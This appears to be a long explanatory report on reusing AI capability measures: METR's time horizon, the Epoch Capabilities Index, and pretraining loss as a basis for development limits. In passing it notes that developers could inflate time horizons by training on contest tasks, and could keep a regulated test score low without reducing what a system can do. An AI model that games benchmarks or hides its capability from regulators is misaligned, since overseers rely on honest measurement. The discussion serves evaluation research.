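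Steel's solution is to compare the two settings only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. Researchers knew that aflatoxins, which are poisons made by mould, cause cancer in rats, but they had not found this effect in mice. They couldn't ethically feed aflatoxins to people, so they compared how rats, mice and humans process the poisons. The early steps are similar in all three species, but at a later step mice break down the dangerous product very effectively, while rats and humans don't. Rats were therefore the better guide to humans. The researchers learned this without tracing the whole process in humans, which is how Steel's method avoids the circle. A late stage is especially informative if every earlier difference that matters would show up there.

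This method has limits. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, a mostly favourable review of the same book, complains that "extrapolation" covers two different problems: reasoning from a sample to a larger population, and reasoning from one population to another. These correspond roughly to the generalisation and extrapolation steps in Kane's validity arguments, and they may need different methods. Russo also points out that medical trials usually establish whether a drug works without describing how, so comparing mechanisms may not be how their results carry over to other populations.

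Khosrowi's objection matters more for AI. The aflatoxin researchers were explaining something that had already happened, since people had been exposed and some had developed liver cancer. Someone planning a policy usually wants to predict the effect of a change that nobody has yet made in that place, and may learn nothing from the existing figures about how people would respond to it. B is in this position before it installs the system, because its records cover only human engineers. Khosrowi suggests that economists should consider qualitative evidence as well. B might learn from an hour with its engineers that nobody writes down missing details, which it would not learn from a count of messy reports.

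Changing the new setting to match the old one can also help. Before the US Federal Communications Commission auctioned broadcasting licences in 1994, experimenters tested several sets of rules in the laboratory. Russo recounts that the Commission used the chosen rules in the real auction, and that the results matched expectations. B could likewise start keeping the same kind of records as A.

The circle is often easier to escape with AI systems than in medicine, because a buyer can try the system on a few tasks first. Suppose B trusts A's 80% for well-specified reports but doubts the 30% for messy ones, so it tries the system on 30 of its own messy reports. It should see about nine successes if the true rate is 30%, and about three if it is 10%. If B infers the lower rate from five or fewer successes and the higher rate from six or more, it will be right about 92% of the time, whichever of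 the two rates is true.

Suppose B sees three successes. Its estimate for all its reports is then 24%, with a standard error of about 4.4 points if the 80% carries over. If B had instead tried 30 reports chosen at random from all its reports, the standard error would have been about 7.8 points, and it would have needed about 95 to get the error down to 4.4. B still had to test in its own setting, but A's results saved it about two thirds of the testing. Partial knowledge of the new setting can therefore be enough to make reuse worthwhile.

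This option isn't available for dangerous abilities, so a regulator has to rely on indirect tests, such as attacks on a copy of a hospital's network. If real networks have staff who notice attacks and the copy doesn't, Steel's advice would be to investigate that difference first.

### The same result, a new decision

Even when the tasks stay the same, a new decision can require a much more accurate estimate. Suppose an engineer at Firm A checks every proposed fix, each check costs $5, and a good fix saves $20. At an estimated success rate of 65%, the firm gains $8 per report. It would break even at 25%, so an error of 20 points in the estimate wouldn't change the decision to use the system.

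A manager then proposes to use the same 65% to decide whether to stop checking fixes. If an unchecked bad fix costs $100, the firm would lose $22 per report, and it would need a success rate of about 83% to break even. The estimate was accurate enough for the earlier decision but is not accurate enough for this one, because an error of 20 points could now change the answer. At 85%, the firm would make a small profit.

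A decision can also change what the model describes. Trott reports one of Steel's examples, an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. But landowners then had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, so they rented machines instead of hiring poorer villagers. Wages suffered, as did the feasts and harvest bonuses that richer farmers had used to keep their workers' goodwill. Even someone who understood the village economy perfectly before the project could have been wrong about the project's effects.

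In a medical example from Pearl and Bareinboim, a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, and drug companies then look for ways to lower cholesterol directly. The original averages may then mislead, because people's cholesterol levels will have new causes. Test scores can become misleading in the same way once something depends on them. An engineer's team has no reason to manipulate a private test for faults, but if a regulator bases a legal limit on that test, the developer gains a reason to keep its score down without reducing what the system can do. Anyone who reuses a score for a rule therefore has to ask whether it will still track ability once people know about the rule. A later section discusses this problem in proposals to limit AI development by a capability index or a training loss.

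### Published results and unknown users

Someone who reuses published results often can't repeat the tests or ask for different ones, so what they can do depends on what the producers published. Suppose A publishes only its overall success rate of 65% and the fact that 70% of its reports are well specified. Many pairs of success rates fit these figures. The system might fix 93% of the bugs in well-specified reports and none in messy ones, or 50% in well-specified reports and 100% in messy ones. Even if both rates carried over to B unchanged, B's overall rate could be anywhere from 19% to 90%. If A had published the separate rates, B could have calculated an overall rate of 40%.

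Bokulich and Parker call processed data of this kind a data model. It might be a table of averages, a corrected set of measurements or a graph. They argue that scientists should judge data models by their adequacy for a purpose, as Parker had argued for theoretical models. They also separate two questions that help with reuse: whether the data would serve the purpose with the method the user has in mind, and whether they could serve it with some method available to the user, given that user's skills, equipment and other information. The rain gauge reading may be too low to use directly, but a meteorologist with wind records and a reliable formula can correct it.

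The same reading can answer a different question. A meteorologist who already knows the rainfall from another source can estimate the wind speed from the shortfall in the gauge. On Mars, the rover Curiosity carried accelerometers and gyroscopes for navigation but no instrument for measuring gravity. Geoscientists recalibrated the navigation data and corrected them for other influences to measure how gravity changed as the rover climbed Mount Sharp. They inferred that the rock beneath was porous, and therefore that the surrounding crater could never have been buried to the height of the mountain, because burial that deep would have compressed the rock.

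Bokulich and Parker call this repurposing, and reserve "reuse" for reanalysing data to answer the same question. The rover data suited a new purpose because the geoscientists had the original measurements and knew how the instruments worked. A published average of the rover's movements would have been useless to them. Bokulich and Parker therefore want a dataset to come with a record of its original purpose and of every later change. An ecologist who knows why colleagues collected some data can guess which errors they tried to avoid and which they may have ignored.

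Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that this standard can fail when the people who use the data aren't the people who generated them. Wallis's example is research on microbiomes, the communities of microbes in places such as the human gut. Benchmarks raise the same difficulty because their designers can't list everyone who will use the scores. One user may need fine distinctions between strong systems, while another needs to know whether weak systems fail safely. If the quality of data depends on the user's purpose, it is unclear what the designers should aim for, or how a reviewer could judge their work before anyone has used it.

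One reply to the objection is that Parker's definitions concern what would happen in a given use, so they don't require the producer to know about that use. The later user can judge whether the data are adequate, which fits the rule that whoever proposes a new use supplies the evidence. This answers the objection in principle, but a user can only judge what the producer has recorded. *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* (2025), a survey of more than 700 microbiome researchers, found that problems with the records that accompany datasets hinder many respondents.

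A producer can also design for a range of likely purposes. Bokulich and Parker accept that accurate and detailed data tend to suit many purposes, even though simpler data are sometimes better for a particular one. For example, a benchmark designer who publishes the result of every attempt lets later users group the tasks in their own way. But nobody can preserve every detail, and choosing which to keep requires some guesswork about future users.

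Bokulich and Parker point out that data producers who claim to have no purpose in mind still have to choose instruments and methods, and those choices shape the data. For instance, a benchmark designer has to decide how many attempts to allow. The designer can report the number without knowing who will read it, and a regulator worried about repeated attacks will then know that a test with one attempt is inadequate.

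These replies successfully defend the idea that the quality of data depends on its purpose. But that idea alone isn't enough to guide producers, who also need some general standards, such as accurate records and separate results for different kinds of task. Wallis is right that asking "adequate for what?" doesn't help a producer who can't find out how the data will be used, though the question is still useful to people who later use the results.

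### How to decide whether to reuse a model

Someone who wants to reuse a capability model or its results can work through the following steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The example is Firm B's decision whether to buy the system, assuming B's costs are the same as A's.

1. Write down the new question, the decision that depends on it and the largest error that the decision can tolerate. With an engineer checking every fix, B needs to know whether the success rate is above 25%.
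2. Compare the old and new uses in target, user, method, circumstances and goal. If the new question is only an easier version of the old one and nothing else has changed, reuse the result.
3. Look for results broken down by whatever affects success. If only an average is available, work out the range of answers it allows. For B this range runs from 19% to 90%, which includes 25%, so the average doesn't settle the matter.
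4. State what has to be the same in both settings, and ask people who know the new setting why it might not be. B's engineers could mention the missing records at this stage.
5. Test the most doubtful assumption on a small sample from the new setting. If that is impossible, compare the stages at which the settings are most likely to differ, and allow for a larger error.
6. Ask whether people will behave differently once the decision depends on the result. This hardly matters for B's private purchase, but it would matter a great deal for a legal limit.
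7. Use the result as it stands, adjust it, or build a new model. If the checks would cost as much as a new evaluation, run the new evaluation.

B's adjusted estimate from A's separate rates was 40%, which would mean a gain of $3 per report. After the trial on 30 messy reports, its estimate is 24%, which would mean a loss of about 20 cents per report. The standard error is 4.4 points, so B can't tell whether it would gain or lose money, but it can be fairly sure that it won't gain $3 per report. Before paying for a more precise estimate, it should find out what it would cost to start keeping records.

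## What can METR's time horizon be used for?

People have probably found more new uses for METR's time horizon than for any other capability model. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), mainly to find out how fast AI systems were improving. It expresses test results as the time a human would need for the same work. Readers have since used it to judge how long a system can work unsupervised, which jobs to give it and when AI will replace programmers.

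### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its main steps are:

1. Collect tasks. The version that METR used for most of 2026 has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
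2. Time people on them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks had no valid human times, so METR used an expert's estimate.
3. Have the system try every task several times, and mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
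4. Fit an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
6. Repeat the fit many times on random samples of the results, drawn with repeats allowed. The middle 95% of the answers form the confidence interval. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.

The curve has the formula

P(success) = σ(b × log₂(h/t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the time horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how much the odds of success change each time the length doubles. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory. Suppose an invented system has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.7:

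| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 98% |

The data can't support the last row, even though it looks as solid as the others. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and b, so its prediction for very short tasks depends heavily on the slope, which is also shaped by results at every other length. If the slope were 0.5, the system would reach 98% at about 1 minute, and if it were 0.9, at about 12 minutes. The 80% point would change by a much smaller factor, from 35 to 83 minutes.

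Testing short tasks directly would help little unless the suite had far more of them. Suppose it has 30 tasks of about five minutes. A system with a true success rate of 98% would pass all 30 about 55% of the time, but so would a system with a rate of 95% about 21% of the time. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, estimated in a January 2026 METR note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole suite contains. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

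The curve is also especially unreliable around five minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship between human time and difficulty, they found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The slope matters more than any one system

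According to Kwa's note, the measure's most important results were the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six or seven months, and a projection that systems would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. The exact horizon of any particular system mattered much less. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half.

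An error that ruins a single estimate can leave the slope nearly intact because the trend covers so many doublings. Suppose horizons really grew from 1 minute to about 17 hours in five years. That is ten doublings, or one every six months. An analyst who simply compares the first and last systems could make these mistakes:

| Error | Doublings the analyst counts | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
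| Every human time is twice too long | 10 in five years | 6 months |
| The latest horizon alone is twice too high | 11 in five years | 5.5 months |
| The same error, but the analyst uses only the last year | 3 in one year, when the truth is 2 | 4 months |

The first error doubles every horizon but doesn't change the slope. The second has a small effect, which would usually be even smaller for a line fitted through many systems. The third makes steady growth look like a sudden acceleration.

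*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports Kwa. This reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were far less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

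Errors that grow with task length matter more because they change the slope of the trend line. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for example, the human times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. Kwa mentions a colleague's similar worry that, because most of the longer tasks have estimated times, a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025. According to METR's announcement of the 228-task suite (2026), only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times. The long-run doubling time nevertheless stayed at 196 days when METR moved from 170 tasks to 228 and combined the old and new estimates.

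### How much modelling choices matter

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised its horizon estimates for recent systems by up to about a quarter. Later that month, METR analyzed what else could change the results, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours.

| Choice or source of error | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way |
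| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent systems |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually 5–10% either way for others |
| Errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best systems, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

The last row is large because human times vary so much. METR estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than they look, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to end up at the top of the list.

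Because of how the curve is fitted, a model's time horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve flatter. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end, so the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR found that giving all systems the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than giving each its own.

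Most of the alternatives lowered the estimate but kept it within METR's published interval. This offers limited reassurance because the interval is so wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, a range that would include almost any reasonable alternative.

*How to game the METR plot* had made the related complaint that few tasks fell within the range of lengths that then determined the best systems' horizons, and that many of those were cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore raise its horizon by training on such contests. METR's analysis partly supports this complaint, since a handful of public machine-learning tasks accounted for most of Opus 4.6's 40% drop. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR considered the scores legitimate. But even without cheating, a few tasks shouldn't be able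 to change a buyer's estimate that much.

### The task suite in late 2026

Systems improved faster than METR could write tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems solved almost all of its tasks. From May, METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A new version, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. If so, a working month is two doublings away, which would take about seven months at the recent rate or 13 at the older one, so Kwa's projection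 of 2030 looks too late.

Cotra, who works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. A working week is at that upper limit. Cotra doesn't take single estimates literally, but the trend gave her a definite prediction that results could prove wrong. This is a good defence of the measure for its original purpose, because showing that progress had been faster than she forecast didn't require an exact horizon for each system.

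But AI systems did poorly on the open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's original suite contains only work that a program can check, and developers can train systems on such work by trial and error. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

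### How long a system can work alone, and what to give it

A 4-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long a system can work without help. METR says systems usually finish several times faster than humans when they succeed. A system could also run for days on a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, but METR counts these as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could easily divide up the problems and work in parallel.

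A four-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that a manager can hand over every task shorter than four hours. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Retrying a failed task may not help either. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager would need to know which third a task belonged to, and couldn't tell from its length.

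The people METR times also start with no knowledge of the project, like a new contractor, so they take longer than a company employee who wrote the code. A job that takes that employee two hours may therefore be harder than a two-hour task in METR's suite.

OpenAI published figures from its own research work in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention:

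| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a system to users. An OpenAI engineer deciding what to delegate would learn more from the type of task than from a time horizon.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such data discredit the whole approach. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted these systems' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into horizons rather than using METR's own measurements, but the gap is much too large for the conversion alone to explain. At 50% success, OpenAI's figures imply a horizon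 of two or three hours, whereas GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's new suite is a working week.

This is a strong objection to using the time horizon to decide what to delegate, but a weaker one to the trend. OpenAI's agents did better on 4–8 hour tasks in October than on 2–4 hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could do at a success rate of 23% more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80%. Both can be true if the agents are completing some longer tasks while still failing at some short ones.

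### Other kinds of work

A horizon measured on software applies to another field only if systems succeed equally often on tasks of the same length there, and often they don't. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times lower, partly because systems saw the screen poorly. The invented system with a 4-hour horizon on software would then have a horizon of about 2.5 to 6 minutes on visual computer use. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

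Some kinds of work may have no meaningful time horizon. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, and OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a system's chance of completing it. Price should roughly follow the hours of work, so expensive jobs should be harder, and Kwa doesn't know why they weren't. If length doesn't predict failure, the curve of success rate against task length is flat, and the point where it crosses 50% is almost meaningless.

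Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues more broadly that the tasks are unrealistic. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and has found that AI systems do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The growth trend may still apply to other work even if the horizon lengths don't, since METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields that started from very different horizons.

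### From a time horizon to a research speedup

Estimating how much faster AI makes a research team requires measuring how long people spend instructing it, checking its answers and redoing the work it gets wrong. Suppose a task takes an engineer 4 hours, and a system with a 4-hour horizon succeeds at it half the time. The engineer spends 10 minutes writing instructions and 50 minutes checking the answer, then does the task by hand if the system fails. The average is 1 hour plus half of 4 hours, or 3 hours, which saves an hour. But if checking takes 2 hours, the average rises to 4 hours 10 minutes, which is slower than working without the system.

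In this example, doubling the horizon raises the success rate to 67% and lowers the two averages to 2 hours 20 minutes and 3 hours 30 minutes. With the same improvement, one engineer goes from a small loss to a modest gain, while the other, who already had a good gain, gets a larger one. Real gains may be smaller, because Kwa expects the remaining failures to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

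METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* covers an experiment in which software developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, even though METR's time horizon was rising quickly at the time. This shows that the time horizon couldn't replace a direct measurement of how fast developers work with AI, but it doesn't mean that today's systems slow people down.

METR relied on evidence other than its time horizon when it studied AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as the rate between March 2024 and October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, and notes that the comparison uses the Epoch index.

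### Forecasting when AI will automate coding

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, made the most ambitious use of the time horizon. It built a forecasting model to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI whose developer would rather lose all its human programmers than lose the AI. The group chose a time horizon that such a system would need, then used METR's data to estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to reach that horizon.

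That forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling takes as long as the last. If the first takes time T and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

Suppose the time horizon is 4 hours, the next doubling takes six months, and an automated coder needs a horizon of about 2,000 hours (one working year). Going from 4 hours to 2,000 takes about nine doublings.

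| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 110% | 81 months |
| 100% | 54 months |
| 90% | 37 months |
| 80% | 26 months |

Past data can hardly show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Three doublings take 18 months at a constant rate and about 16 months if each is 10% shorter than the last. That two-month difference is smaller than the six-month shift along the trend caused by a twofold error in a single horizon. Kwa says that changing only how much each doubling shortens in the AI Futures Project's model could move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Even if the long-run slope is well measured, the forecast also depends on how the slope will change.

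Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, either. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project lowered its required 80% horizon from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every six months, that change alone brings the forecast arrival of an automated coder forward by more than nine months. This and similar changes, together with METR's new data, moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

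The group had called METR's measure the best available benchmark for this kind of extrapolation, but it acknowledged the problems. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses" and that they weren't sure any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading developers), and they also tried using revenue.

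In their November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. The biggest single source for the new forecast was METR's Anthropic study, from which they calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. They also extrapolated staff reports of uplift, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated, and the extra uplift that came with each point on the Epoch index. These simple methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and none of them extrapolates METR's time horizon.

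Flaws in the METR chart are therefore a poor reason to reject the November forecast. A better reason for caution is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasting methods also aren't independent, since the two most important ones use data from the same company. If Anthropic's recent speed is a temporary burst, several of the predicted dates will be wrong together.

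## Can an index of capability or a training loss set a limit on AI development?

Forecasters who doubted the time horizon turned partly to the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using pretraining loss to limit how far developers may go before safety research catches up. Both measures were designed to describe or plan progress. Using them to set a limit is different, because companies would have to stop at a certain result, and they have some control over that result.

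### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks

A benchmark can't separate systems that all score about 0% because it is too hard for them, or about 100% because it is too easy. Systems improve so quickly that most benchmarks are informative only briefly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts about 40 benchmarks on one scale to show trends over a longer period than any single benchmark can cover. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the resulting index.

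The method resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

expected score = σ(a(C − D))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose an old system scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and a new system scores 50% on a hard one. A third system scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the hard one. If a is 1 for both benchmarks, the third system's capability is 2.2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2.2 below the hard one's. The new system is therefore 4.4 units more capable than the old one, although the two have no benchmark in common.

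The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It built the index to compare systems and follow long-term trends. The index costs little to produce because it reuses existing results, but a system needs at least four benchmark scores to get a rating. Ho and colleagues also suggested using it as an early warning that AI was speeding up its own development. In simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months.

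Progress has sped up. The first reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024, and the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since then. The rate for other systems is 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar change in METR's time horizon and in a mathematics index, but not in WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. The three measures that show faster progress rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train systems by trial and error, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

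### Anthropic's search for an acceleration

Anthropic adapted the index to look for a change in its own progress. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes by an outside writer, this version draws on about 300 systems and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

Anthropic fitted a straight line to the eight systems that had advanced its own frontier, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, equal to five months of progress at that rate. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, within the normal error.

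One high data point doesn't show whether progress has sped up or jumped once. Opus 4.7 doesn't settle the question either, because it was weaker than a system Anthropic already had. METR's later graph of Anthropic's scores included unreleased systems and showed a trend of 29 points a year, about twice the old slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well.

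The cause of the speed-up is uncertain too. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the slope of OpenAI's index scores roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning systems, while Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have had the same speed-up later, in which case its progress could stay at the new rate. If AI is instead speeding up the research, progress could become faster still. The index scores so far fit both explanations.

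### Order and distance

Some critics object that benchmark scales rank systems but don't measure the distances between them. Suppose three systems, released a year apart, score 120, 130 and 140. Stretching the top of the scale could turn these scores into 120, 130 and 150. The order is the same, and a curve of a different shape would fit the test results equally well, but steady progress now looks like acceleration.

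The index sets the distances between scores by assuming a particular S-shaped curve, on which each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. This gives a point a definite meaning, but only in terms of benchmark results. A system that goes from never making scientific breakthroughs to making one in 100 attempts may change the world more than one that goes from 50 in 100 to 90. Claims that progress has doubled in speed therefore need a stated scale.

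A rule that no system may score above 165 on a capability index requires only that more capable systems score higher. But choosing 165 requires knowing what systems with that score can do, and we can't learn that from the score alone. One system could score 165 because it is excellent at hacking, and another because it is excellent at mathematics.

### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of its training:

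L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the system assigned to the token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The evaluator supplies the first three words and looks up the probability that the system assigned to "chocolate". The evaluator repeats this for every token and averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities. The result is also called log-perplexity, and its exponential is perplexity. Lower values are better for both.

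The numbers are easier to read as a typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean, e^−L), assuming that OpenAI's published figures are averages per token:

| Log-perplexity | Where it appears in OpenAI's figures | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| Under 0.80 | The newest systems | Over 45% |
| 0.68–0.70 | A level that OpenAI expects to bring major new abilities | About 50% |

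Developers mainly use loss to plan training. They train several small networks, plot their losses against the computing power used, and extend the curve to predict how well a much larger network will do before they pay for it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a system will be after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). For this planning, a company compares its own networks on the same text, so many of the measure's peculiarities cancel out.

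Loss doesn't measure success at tasks, or even how often a system's first choice is correct. Suppose two systems each choose between two words at ten points in a text. The first gives the correct word a probability of 51% every time, so its first choice is always right, but its loss is 0.67. The second gives the correct word 99% nine times and 40% once, so its first choice is wrong once, but its loss is only 0.10. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result about a common type of language model. If such a model predicts one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity.

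### The proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's systems in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities emerge mainly as systems get better at compressing text, which is equivalent to predicting it, so a measure based on perplexity could be a shared benchmark for general intelligence. In the essay's central passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to current methods of monitoring a system's written reasoning.

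Loss has advantages as the basis for a limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports Pachocki's point that loss has remained a reliable gauge while benchmarks have become outdated within months. Loss also works the same way no matter how much of the development AI does. Because developers can forecast loss, they could often tell before a large training run whether it would cross the limit, whereas they can't calculate an index score until they have a system to test.

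*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Pachocki's essay predicts further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Developers could still reasonably decide to stop before a level that no system has reached, but their choice would reflect how cautious they want to be, because nobody has measured the danger there.

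There may not be long to choose a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the first rate and about eight months at the second.

The acceleration may be partly an artefact. OpenAI measured the losses on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that recent systems do better on it because developers now train them more heavily on code. Capability indices don't show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch may arise because systems differ in how much they benefit from producing more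 output tokens.

### What the loss leaves out

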